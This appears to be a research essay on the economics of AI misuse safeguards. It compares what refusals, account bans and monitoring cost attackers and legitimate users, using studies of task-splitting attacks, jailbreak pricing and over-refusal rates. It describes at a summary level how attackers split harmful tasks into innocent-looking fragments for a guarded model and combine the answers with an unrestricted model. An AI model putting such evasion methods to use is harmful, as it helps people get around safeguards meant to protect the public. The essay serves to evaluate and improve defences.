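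In Greenblatt's example, an attacker who can replace accounts needs about 105 requests to get 100 answers and loses about five accounts. Replacing them at $40 each costs roughly $200. If each replacement requires a convincing false identity at $2,000, the total is about $10,000, and the attacker risks getting caught each time.

Costly accounts affect attackers more than most legitimate users, who need only one. In Sun and colleagues' tests on new kinds of task, an attacker who used a new account for every request needed about 3.5 accounts per task. The table uses the earlier example, in which a task costs $100 without safeguards and a legitimate user pays $102 with them. It leaves out planning costs and assumes the legitimate user already has an account.

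| Price of a new account | Added cost per split task | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $7 | 1.05 |
| $40 | $138 | 2.3 |
| $500 | $1,725 | 17.9 |

The highest ratio is possible only if the attacker has no cheaper option. The $250 unrestricted model in the earlier example would again limit the ratio to about 2.45. An attacker could also lower the cost by stealing other customers' accounts, or by using each account for several tasks if the provider doesn't ban it first.

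Occasional users lose some of the advantage that regular customers have. Someone who pays $40 for an account and uses it for one task has a total cost of $142, which lowers the ratio in the middle row to about 1.7. A provider can avoid this by leaving ordinary help open to everyone and requiring proof of identity only for the most sensitive requests, as verified access programmes do.

Sun and colleagues list other measures that could give a provider the missing information, such as payment records, a customer's reputation and limits on how fast an account can send requests. They also suggest privacy-preserving credentials, which could let people show they meet a requirement without revealing who they are. A credential that also limited each person to one account would make bans last without attaching a name to every request. Searching everyone's conversations for related fragments is harder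 to reconcile with privacy. Liao and colleagues point out that the provider would have to store sensitive histories and control who can read them, and would still miss anything an attacker asked another company's model.

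## Does the difference grow or shrink as models become more capable?

The costs in these studies apply to particular models, which developers replace every few months. Some of the resulting changes should widen the difference in cost between harmful and legitimate use. As guarded models become able to finish longer tasks, legitimate users can hand over more of their work at once, while attackers still have to split their tasks into pieces and combine the answers. Stronger models may also be better at recognising a harmful purpose and monitoring traffic.

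Other changes should narrow the difference. Stronger guarded models give better answers to fragments of a task, and stronger unrestricted models are better at planning those fragments and can do more of the task alone. Cheaper computing also helps attackers.

### Handing over longer tasks

When models could do only short tasks, everybody had to split up longer work. A programmer with a three-day job asked for one piece at a time and put the results together, much as an attacker would. As models take on longer tasks, legitimate users have to do less of this splitting and combining.

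METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

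Suppose a job would take a skilled person 24 hours, and each piece costs $10 to plan, check and fit together with the rest. If the model can handle only an hour of work at a time, a legitimate user and an attacker both pay $240. If it can handle the whole job, the legitimate user pays $10, but an attacker who still has to split the job into one-hour pieces to hide its purpose pays $240.

The gain in ordinary work may be smaller than METR's figures suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that the models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the trend predicted. Real work is messier than tests that a program can grade, and legitimate users may still have to divide much of it into smaller tasks.

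### Better answers and more refusals

Liao and colleagues, who built the search model that groups requests by purpose, also tested whether larger models give attackers more useful answers. They started with 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of 12 fields. For each aim, an unrestricted model with 14 billion parameters wrote five questions and reworded them to sound neutral. Another model answered each question separately, in one to three sentences. The unrestricted model then combined the answers and was told to add nothing of its own.

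Only the model that answered the questions varied. It was a Qwen3 model from Alibaba, a Gemma3 model from Google, or one of two larger commercial models. Four AI judges compared the finished results in pairs and from each pair chose the one that gave more practical help with the harmful aim. A comparison counted if at least three judges agreed. In both the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger models tended to produce more useful results.

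Larger models also refused more of the questions, which suggests that they recognised the purpose more often.

| Model answering | Refused outright | Refused but gave useful information | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 94.7% |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 84.0% |
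| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.0% |

GPT-5.2 refused the most questions, at least in part, but more than 90% of its refusals still contained something useful. In the robot example, a model might decline to discuss robots and then explain how to choose a motor for a wheelchair, which is all the builder wanted to know. DeepSeek-Chat refused outright more often, and its results were less useful than those of several smaller models. Recognising a harmful purpose therefore helps only if the model also withholds the useful part.

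OpenAI now rewards this same behaviour, because a general answer spares legitimate users a refusal. That goal conflicts here with preventing misuse. A partial answer is safe if the general principle it gives is harmless on its own, but an attacker who splits up a task may need only the general principle from each answer.

Liao and colleagues' results show which models were more useful than others, but they don't measure misuse uplift, because the researchers didn't test what the unrestricted model could do without help. That model was much larger than Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma3-1B, so an attacker who already had it would probably gain little from using either.

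The judges may also have rewarded confident detail that was wrong. When they scored each result separately on a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.85 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98. It's hard to believe that such a small model actually helped nearly as much as GPT-5.2. The judges disagreed about the best models, too. In comparisons between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2, at least three agreed in 81% of cases, but all four agreed in only 21%.

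There is other evidence that stronger models recognise more fragments. In the simulated company, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused at least one fragment in more of the split tasks than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini did. Neither study included matched controls, so we can't tell whether the stronger models had found signs of a harmful purpose or would also have refused legitimate users who asked the same questions.

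Larger monitors don't always catch more. Liao and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a request together with five related ones and asked whether the purpose was harmful. The models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights flagged 72%, 74% and 59% of the harmful requests. The largest model missed the most, but 95% of the requests it flagged were harmful, compared with 86% for the smallest. It may simply have needed stronger evidence to flag a request, and a provider could perhaps adjust that threshold.

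### A theorem about scale

Liao and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens when models learn their training data better. The idea is that the parts of a forbidden answer may already be scattered through the data, even if nobody has ever written the whole answer down. A model that reproduces the parts more faithfully then gives an attacker better material to combine. The theorem says

|R − R\*| ≤ √(kΔ / 2)

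where

- k is the number of fragments, each of which the attacker asks in a separate conversation.
- R is the chance that the combined answers amount to something forbidden.
- R\* is what that chance would be if the answers came from an ideal model that had learned the patterns in its training data perfectly.
- Δ is the excess loss, a measure of how far the real model's answers are from the ideal model's. It is zero for a perfect match, and larger models usually have a smaller one.

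The proof has three steps:

1. Excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal model's answers and the real model's. This is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.
2. The conversations are separate, so the divergences of the k answers add up to kΔ. Combining the answers cannot increase that total.
3. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, if two sets of probabilities have a divergence of D, the chance of any event differs between them by at most √(D/2).

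Suppose an attacker asks five questions and R\* is 60%. If Δ is 0.004, the right-hand side is √0.01, or 0.1, so the real risk is between 50% and 70%. If Δ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.5, and the risk could be from 10% to 100%. Once Δ reaches 0.4, the right-hand side is 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem no longer narrows the range of possible risk.

A real model could easily exceed that limit, because Δ adds up the excess loss on every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. An excess loss of 0.004 per token brings Δ to 0.4 for a 100-token answer. Safety training also increases Δ, because it deliberately moves a model's answers away from the patterns in its original training data.

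Even a tight bound shows only that a model with a small Δ has a risk close to R\*. The risk can approach R\* from above or below, so the bound doesn't prove that risk rises with scale. In the example, a larger model might reduce Δ from 0.1 to 0.004 while the risk fell from 90% to 65%. If the training data contained none of the necessary parts, R\* would be near zero, and so would a better model's risk.

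Liao and colleagues tested the underlying idea on a harmless task. They took 100 sets of instructions from the how-to website WikiHow, broke each into separate facts, and added only the facts to ordinary web text. They trained small models of five sizes on this text and measured the probability each model assigned to the original instructions, which were not in the training text. Larger models assigned the instructions a higher probability.

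The paper describes the experiment's comparison group in two different ways. According to the appendix, the comparison models learned facts from 100 other sets of instructions and then took the same test. If so, the first models' advantage came from having seen the right facts, and it grew with model size, as the theory predicts. The main text instead suggests that the training data contained supporting facts for both groups of instructions. In that case, it isn't clear why the models would do better on one group than the other.

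The paper's models were tiny, with only three layers, and a model can give the instructions a higher probability while still being very unlikely to write them out. A second result shows that the risk is at least e⁻ᴸ, where L is the total loss on one particular forbidden text. For a text of 100 tokens with an average loss of 1 per token, that minimum is e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

### How much depends on the unrestricted model

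Liao and colleagues varied the model that answered the fragments, whereas Russinovich and colleagues varied the unrestricted model that planned them and found large differences. On the CyBench hacking puzzles, Gemma-4-31B recovered 8 of 14 tasks by consulting GPT-5.5, while Gemma-4-12B recovered 2 of 21.

Those fractions aren't directly comparable, because each model's list contained the tasks it had failed when working alone. The published counts allow a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5 could solve 32 of the CyBench tasks and 23 of the harder BountyBench tasks. The table shows how many of those each unrestricted model solved alone, and the total after it consulted GPT-5.5 about the rest.

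| Unrestricted model | CyBench, alone | CyBench, with GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, alone | BountyBench, with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 18 | 26 | 14 | 17 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 22 | 14 | 14 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 11 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 |

Size alone didn't determine how much a model gained from help. Muse-Glimmer-30B is almost as large as Gemma-4-31B, but it recovered none of the BountyBench tasks. A model's success without help didn't reliably predict its gain either. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B each solved 14 BountyBench tasks alone, but only Gemma solved more by consulting GPT-5.5.

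One BountyBench task shows what went wrong for Muse-Glimmer. Gemma inspected the files on its own machine, queried the guarded model about one obstacle at a time, tested each answer and succeeded after three consultations. Muse-Glimmer consulted Claude Opus 4.8 up to 27 times in one attempt and still failed. It repeatedly sent Opus requests to read files that only Muse-Glimmer could open, and returned to questions that Opus had already answered.

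Changing the guarded model usually made less difference. On the CyBench tasks that appeared on both lists, Muse-Glimmer recovered the same six with GPT-5.5 and with Opus 4.8. Qwen recovered four with either model and a fifth only with GPT-5.5. The two guarded models may have been too similar for this to be a strong test, but the results suggest that success was often limited by the unrestricted model's ability to use the answers.

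If so, attackers who split tasks could benefit more from an improvement in unrestricted models than from an equal improvement in guarded ones. Russinovich and colleagues expect that larger unrestricted models might gain even more from consultation than Gemma-4-31B did. That may be true of tasks that no unrestricted model can solve alone. On a fixed set of tasks, however, the gain has to shrink eventually, because consultation could add at most two tasks for a model that could solve 30 of the 32 CyBench tasks alone.

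Brown and colleagues' results on biology questions are an example of this later stage. GPT-5's help raised the score of a small unrestricted model but did not raise the score of Qwen3-235B.

### How far behind are unrestricted models?

The outside option depends largely on the quality of models with downloadable weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far they trail the best closed models, which companies keep on their own machines. For each downloadable model, Raschka found the date when the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as high on an index of general ability.

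On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship models were between 71 and 130 days behind when their weights came out, so the lag has shown no steady trend across these releases since 2024.

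Other measures give a similar lag. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. The lag also appears to have shortened since last year. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for two leading Chinese models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

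The lag may be longer for the work that matters most to attackers. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones may better predict performance on unfamiliar tasks. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). He has a commercial interest in the comparison, but he may also have seen unpublished test results.

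Most people also can't run the best downloadable models privately. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the best downloadable model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top model of any kind on a widely used index, and the best that fitted on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 chips. An attacker could rent that hardware or use a company that hosts the model, but would then pay more or give someone else a chance to notice the misuse.

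If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, unrestricted models that are four months behind guarded ones can handle tasks a little under half as long. When guarded models can handle 27-hour tasks, unrestricted ones would manage about 12 hours, or about five if the lag were nine months. If the lag stays constant, the ratio between the two task lengths stays constant too, but the gap in hours keeps growing.

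### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can make downloadable models a worse alternative for people seeking to do harm by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Disabling a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

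The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model. If each attempt at a hacking task cost $100, the average cost of a success would rise from about $110 to $123. The increase could be much larger for any tasks that depend on exactly the knowledge that Moonshot removed.

A downloadable model that knows less about hacking is also less able to help legitimate users with it. Such a model might have been less useful to Hugging Face when it investigated its break-in.

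### What falling prices do

Epoch AI has also measured how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls, by finding the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks at different dates (Roodman and Bye, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), puts the average fall at about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok's *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) notes that the price of scoring about 75% on one test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in mid-2026.

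The decline slows from 66% a quarter at first to 32% after two years, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish news article about the report. Even at 32% a quarter, the decline is almost fivefold over a year.

When computing prices fall, attackers save more if a model does the planning. Suppose splitting a task costs $300, with $100 for computing and $200 for the attacker's time. A 13-fold fall in computing prices reduces the total to about $208. If a model does the planning too, the whole $300 is for computing, and the total falls to about $23. In most tests of splitting, a model already wrote the fragments and combined the answers, so the second case may become normal for tasks that models can plan well.

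Legitimate users benefit from the same fall in prices. They also gain fully when guarded models get cheaper, while an attacker who splits a task between guarded and unguarded models has to pay for both. Neither side saves on things that computing can't replace, such as laboratory equipment, a convincing false identity or an expert's time to check the result.

### Three scenarios

The overall effect depends on which models improve. The table compares three possibilities, using invented costs. At the start, the guarded model can do a task for $100 when it doesn't refuse, and refusals add an average of $2 for legitimate users. An attacker can complete the task by splitting it up for $300, including $200 for planning the pieces and combining the results. Using the unrestricted model alone costs $600, because it usually fails and someone has to check each attempt. Jailbreaking the guarded model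 costs too much to be worthwhile.

| | Start | 1. Only the guarded model improves | 2. The unrestricted model improves too | 3. The unrestricted model can do the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, if the guarded model is willing | $100 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Legitimate user pays | $102 | $42 | $42 | $42 |
| Splitting | $300 | $220 | $100 | $80 |
| Unrestricted model alone | $600 | $600 | $150 | $45 |
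| Attacker pays | $300 | $220 | $100 | $45 |
| Added by safeguards | $200 | $180 | $60 | $5 |
| Cost ratio | 2.9 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.07 |

In the first scenario, the guarded model does the whole task more cheaply, but an attacker still has to plan the fragments and combine the answers, and better answers save only a little of that work. The cost ratio rises from 2.9 to 5.2, so safeguards put attackers at a greater relative disadvantage. But the cost of the harmful task also falls from $300 to $220, so an attacker willing to pay at most $250 would go ahead after the improvement but not before it.

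In the second scenario, the unrestricted model has become better at planning and combining, as Gemma-4-31B was compared with Gemma-4-12B. Splitting now costs the attacker $100, while using the unrestricted model alone would cost $150, so splitting matters most in this scenario. The guarded model's refusals more than double the attacker's costs, but they add only $60.

In the third scenario, the attacker has no reason to use the guarded model. The unrestricted model does the whole task for $45, only $5 more than the guarded model would cost if it didn't refuse.

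Refusals can then hinder legitimate users more than attackers. If a specialist in a sensitive field has a quarter of such tasks refused, and each refusal costs $40, the average cost per task is $50 and the cost ratio falls to 0.9. Some specialists would switch to the unrestricted model too.

Which scenario applies depends on the harmful task. Writing convincing text for a fraud already seems to fit the third, since in Mai and colleagues' tests an unrestricted model from 2024 scored higher for readiness than any guarded model. Many of the CyBench tasks fit the second or third, depending on which unrestricted model the attacker has. The first probably describes the hardest tasks that only the newest guarded models can do, but researchers have few measurements of those, partly because companies' safeguards hinder testing.

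### How long refusals can make a difference

A given task will usually move from the first scenario to the third. At first only the guarded model can do it, then an unrestricted model becomes good enough to use the guarded one's help, and finally the unrestricted model can do it alone. Downloadable models lag closed ones by about four months, so this sequence may take less than a year. It could take longer where attackers can't afford the hardware, or where developers have removed the relevant knowledge.

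By then, guarded models will be able to do new tasks, and the sequence will repeat for those tasks. Whether refusals remain valuable therefore depends on whether attackers need the newest capabilities to cause serious harm.

Some kinds of harm don't get harder to cause as models improve, because the target stays much the same. People don't become harder to deceive at the rate that models improve, so a model that can write a persuasive scam letter today will still be useful to criminals in two years. Similarly, a pathogen that is dangerous now will still be dangerous when unrestricted models can help someone produce it, unless governments have improved vaccines, surveillance or controls on materials by then. Refusals can delay such misuse, but how much the delay helps depends on what others do in that time.

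If defenders in computer security use the strongest guarded models to find and fix flaws, they may remove most of the flaws that a model four months behind could find. Attackers would then need capabilities close to the newest, so refusals would remain useful even though each individual attack soon became easy.

That depends on defenders fixing flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on the period between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already fixed those flaws, but the fixes had not yet reached users.

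The answer also depends on whether defenders can use the stronger models. When a guarded model refuses a defender's request and the defender turns to a downloadable model, the defender has the same tools as attackers and loses the four-month lead. Refusing security requests can therefore reduce the advantage that refusals are meant to protect, unless the people who repair flaws have verified access.

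## How can the difference in cost be measured?

Those scenarios use invented costs because none of the studies described so far measured every cost in the ratio. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes, and the over-refusal rate instead. These rates can help a developer compare two versions of a safeguard under the same conditions, but they don't show how much more a harmful task costs than a legitimate one.

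### Why the two rates don't give a cost

The two percentages usually come from unrelated sets of prompts. A model that refuses every question about viruses and answers everything else can score well on both, even though it refuses virologists' legitimate questions. Another problem is that some supposedly harmful prompts are harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that one published set of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and the test counts an answer to it as a successful attack.

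A model can also have a low attack success rate because it lacks ability. *Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests models that operate software tools, pairs harmful requests with legitimate ones, such as requesting a bribe and paying an authorised invoice. Neither Claude Haiku 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro took any harmful actions in the paired tasks. But Gemini completed all 110 legitimate requests and Haiku only 61, so Haiku may have avoided some of the harm only because it couldn't complete the tasks.

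Neither percentage accounts for effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) gives the example of one model that writes a defamatory article on the first attempt and another that writes it only on the tenth. If the test allows ten attempts, both score 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one jailbreak method 392 attempts per prompt and the other only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

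They also sent harmful prompts, with no jailbreak, to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that makes its answers vary widely. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88%. The cost of relying on repetition also includes the work of finding the useful answer among the 50.

The AI judges that grade the answers add another source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems against which attacks succeed half the time, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of each system's answers. The judge's labels give a success rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because its mistakes tend to be false alarms on the first and missed harmful answers on the second.

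Both rates also leave out the outside option. Misuse uplift accounts for it, but still measures a difference between success rates rather than a cost.

Some researchers have tried to build effort into the success rate. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, give each successful attack a score of

1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²

where K is the number of requests after the first and N is the maximum allowed. An attack that uses every request still scores 0.8, so it looks only a fifth worse than one that works immediately. The 0.2 is their choice, not a measurement of what requests cost an attacker. Failed attacks score zero however much effort they took.

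Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the computation an attack needs to succeed half the time, and treat it as infinite if the attack never reaches that rate. One simple attack had similar success rates on three sizes of the same model (99%, 98% and 94% of prompts), but the computation it needed to reach 50% rose from 8.2 trillion operations for the smallest to 22.8 trillion for the largest. Part of that rise is unrelated to safety, since larger models need more computation to answer anything. The total also includes the computation the provider uses to run the target model, and it leaves out the attacker's time.

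### A protocol for measuring both sides

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers take five steps: state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also encourages developers to show their reasoning to outside reviewers. The five steps are about stopping attackers, and a developer could complete them all without learning how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users.

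The protocol below covers both sides, using methods that different research teams have mostly used separately.

1. Choose a type of attacker and a budget, such as a novice who can spend $1,000 on a task.
2. Pair each harmful task with a legitimate one that needs the same skills and about the same amount of work. If the model refuses to help with robots, the partner of building a robot that climbs ramps might be repairing a wheelchair that climbs them.
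3. Have people attempt the tasks with the safeguards on and with them off. Assign people at random, and don't give anyone the same task twice, because it is easier the second time. Those playing attackers can jailbreak the model or split the task. Those playing legitimate users can reword requests, apply for verified access or switch models.
4. Have others attempt the harmful tasks with only an unrestricted model, and others with no AI.
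5. For every attempt, record the money spent, the number of requests, the hours of work, the accounts lost and the quality of the result. Count a task as completed only if the result meets a standard set in advance. Where finishing a harmful task would be dangerous, use a harmless substitute of similar difficulty.
6. For each condition, divide everything spent, including on failures, by the number of completed tasks. Then calculate the cost ratio and its margin of error.

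The third step requires a version of the model without safeguards, so only a developer, or someone the developer trusts, can carry it out. Bans also complicate that step, since a tester who keeps losing accounts can't finish. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the testers' accounts open, telling them when a ban would have happened and adding a time penalty.

Researchers have already made some suitable pairs of tasks. Every task in *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, has a benign twin with the same steps and one changed fact that makes the final action safe. A model that stops in both cases is refusing indiscriminately, and one that can't finish the benign task may lack the ability. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses 101 pairs of harmful and benign requests from one public test and 150 from another. These sets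 are meant to test whether agents do harm, so someone would still have to measure what each task costs to complete.

### A worked example

Suppose a team tests 20 pairs of tasks with a budget of $1,000 per attempt, including the testers' time. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | Completed | Spent on completed tasks | Spent on unfinished tasks | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
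| Harmful, safeguards off | 20 of 20 | $2,000 | $0 | $100 |
| Harmful, safeguards on | 12 of 20 | $4,800 | $8,000 | $1,067 |
| Harmful, unrestricted model only | 15 of 20 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $600 |
| Legitimate, safeguards off | 20 of 20 | $2,000 | $0 | $100 |
| Legitimate, safeguards on | 20 of 20 | $2,400 | $0 | $120 |

With the safeguards on, the testers ran out of money on eight harmful tasks after spending $1,000 on each. Statisticians call these observations censored, because the team knows only that each task would have cost more than $1,000. If the team ignored those tasks, the average cost would be $400, and the safeguards would look weak because the average left out the tasks on which they worked best. If the team counted each as costing exactly $1,000, the average would be $640, which is still too low because the true costs are higher.

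Dividing all the spending by the 12 successes gives $1,067. This is a good estimate if each further dollar has the same chance of finishing the task, but not if some tasks are impossible for these testers at any price. The median doesn't depend on that assumption. If the tenth and eleventh cheapest tasks cost $600 and $700, the median is $650, whatever the unfinished ones would have cost.

Attackers would choose the unrestricted model, because it costs them $600 per completed task instead of $1,067. The cost ratio is therefore

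($600 / $100) ÷ ($120 / $100) = 5

If the team had not tested the unrestricted model, it would have reported a ratio of 8.9. Even a ratio of 5 may be too high, because an attacker who could tell which route suited each task would pay less than $600 on average.

Twenty pairs also leave a wide margin of error. If costs vary as much as the equal-chance assumption implies, and the groups are independent, the 95% range for the ratio is roughly 2 to 12. Narrowing the range to between 3 and 8 would take about 80 pairs.

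If the testers had spent $20,000 without completing any of the harmful tasks with the safeguards on, they could still estimate a minimum cost using a standard approximation called the rule of three. They would divide the spending by three to get about $6,700, and could be 95% confident that the average cost per success is at least that much. Timm and colleagues used the same rule to get their figure of over $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In this example, however, raising the cost to $6,700 or more wouldn't change the cost ratio, because attackers could still use the unrestricted model for $600.

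### The break-even factor

The cost ratio doesn't show whether a safeguard is worth having, partly because there are so many more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, give a formula for how much worse a harmful completion has to be than a false refusal for a safeguard to break even:

k\* = ((1 − π) / π) × (added false refusals / prevented harmful completions)

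Here π is the share of requests that are harmful. The added false refusals are expressed as a percentage of legitimate requests, and the prevented completions as a percentage of harmful ones.

Suppose that 0.1% of requests are harmful (π = 0.1%), and that a filter raises the false refusal rate by one percentage point and lowers the rate of harmful completions by 50 points. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are legitimate. The filter adds 999 false refusals and prevents 50 harmful completions, so k\* is 999 / 50, or about 20. The filter is worth having if a harmful completion is at least about 20 times as bad as a false refusal. If a false refusal costs a user $40, a harmful completion has to do at least about $800 of harm to justify the filter.

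This rearranges Anderljung and Hazell's comparison of prevented harm and lost value. k\* is very sensitive to π, the share of requests that are harmful. It is about 2 if one request in 100 is harmful and about 200 if one in 10,000 is.

Zhang and colleagues found that some models refuse more requests when the user attaches a blank picture, and they applied the formula to this accidental safeguard. With the picture, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 63 of 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, compared with 12 without it. It completed none of 100 harmful requests with the picture, compared with 18 without it. The picture therefore raised false refusals by 51 percentage points and reduced completed harmful requests by 18 points, a ratio of 2.8. For GPT-4o mini, the ratio was 6.8. If 0.1% of such requests were harmful, k\* would be about 2,800 for Claude and 6,800 for GPT-4o mini.

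Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on these ratios because so few harmful completions were left to prevent. GPT-4o mini's ratio depends on only five, so one or two more or fewer would change it substantially.

The refusal rates describe sensitive-sounding requests, so π should also be the harmful share of those requests, which is probably higher than the harmful share of all requests. The picture hardly affected Claude's answers to ordinary requests, so applying the 51 points to all of its traffic would greatly exaggerate the number of false refusals.

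The formula leaves out the severity of each harm, answers that help only partly, and other ways to get the same help. For example, if 40 of the 50 people the filter stops finish the job with an unrestricted model, the filter prevents only 10 harmful completions, and k\* rises from 20 to about 100.

### Weighing harms and refusals

Some harmful answers are easy to act on and others need a laboratory. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose to take this into account with the formula

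expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the harm, given the answer

They assume that this probability falls as the cost of carrying out the harm rises, where cost includes expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles. An AI model rated the severity and cost of each request on a short scale, and people checked a sample of the ratings.

Chen and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests more reliably when the harm was expensive to carry out. Among requests of moderate severity, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights gave harmful help with 34.4% of the cheapest and none of the most expensive. Most harmful requests in two large collections of real chatbot conversations were for things that cost little to carry out, while the requests in standard safety tests were for more expensive ones. People may therefore learn little from a safety test about the most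 commonly attempted misuse.

The ratings are too crude to use directly in a cost calculation. A harm rated 4 for cost isn't necessarily half as likely as one rated 2, and nobody has checked the ratings against what people do after getting an answer. The rated costs also arise after the attacker has the answer, so they differ from the costs that safeguards impose.

The total cost of a harmful act includes both getting the instructions and carrying them out. If refusals add $500 to the cost of getting instructions that cost $100 to carry out, the total rises sixfold. If the instructions require $50,000 of equipment, it rises by 1%. Refusals could therefore deter cheap harms more than expensive ones, if the attacker can't easily get the same instructions elsewhere.

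Clymer and colleagues offer a way to replace the ratings with probabilities. They estimate yearly harm as

a × D × average chance of success

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The average depends on how long attackers would keep going. Suppose half of attackers give up after a month and half after four months, with success rates of 5% and 20% if the model has no safeguards. The average is 12.5%. If safeguards slow the work enough to reduce those rates to 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5%. Subtracting the average for attackers who don't have the model gives its contribution. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends this kind of calculation as a way to set a limit on risk and judge safeguards against it.

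The closest method for measuring the loss from a refusal comes from outside the study of misuse. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 15,000 questions, half of which they should decline because information is missing or the question contradicts itself. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns one point. A needless refusal loses C points, with C set at 2, and a wrong answer loses L points, with L varying by question. To set L, AI judges picked from groups of four questions the one where a mistake would matter most and the one where it would matter least.

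Under these rules, a model should answer an answerable question if its chance of being right is at least

(L − C) / (1 + L)

If the model loses 20 points for a mistake and 2 for a needless refusal, it should be at least 86% sure before it answers. If it lost 8 points for a needless refusal, 57% would be enough. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 only 61%, but GPT-5 scored slightly higher overall because it declined more of the questions it should have declined.

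Lei and colleagues chose the penalty of 2 themselves, reasoning that a user who gets a needless refusal has to seek help elsewhere. Their test gives every needless refusal the same penalty, but a refusal does much more harm to a security analyst during a break-in than to a student revising for an exam. A protocol like the one above would supply measured values for different users.

### What is hard to measure

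Nobody knows π for most kinds of misuse. A provider can count the harmful requests it detects but not those it misses. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, experts who read 10,000 requests chosen at random have a 37% chance of finding none. They would also miss parts of a harmful task that were chosen to look harmless on their own.

Attackers adapt, so a measured cost can become outdated even if the safeguards don't change. Timm and colleagues calculated the price of a jailbreak for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests before testing the promising ones on about 100. In a typical subject area, this attacker would pay $164 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, while one who tested every candidate fully would pay $925. The ranking of models by price stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the dollar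 figures.

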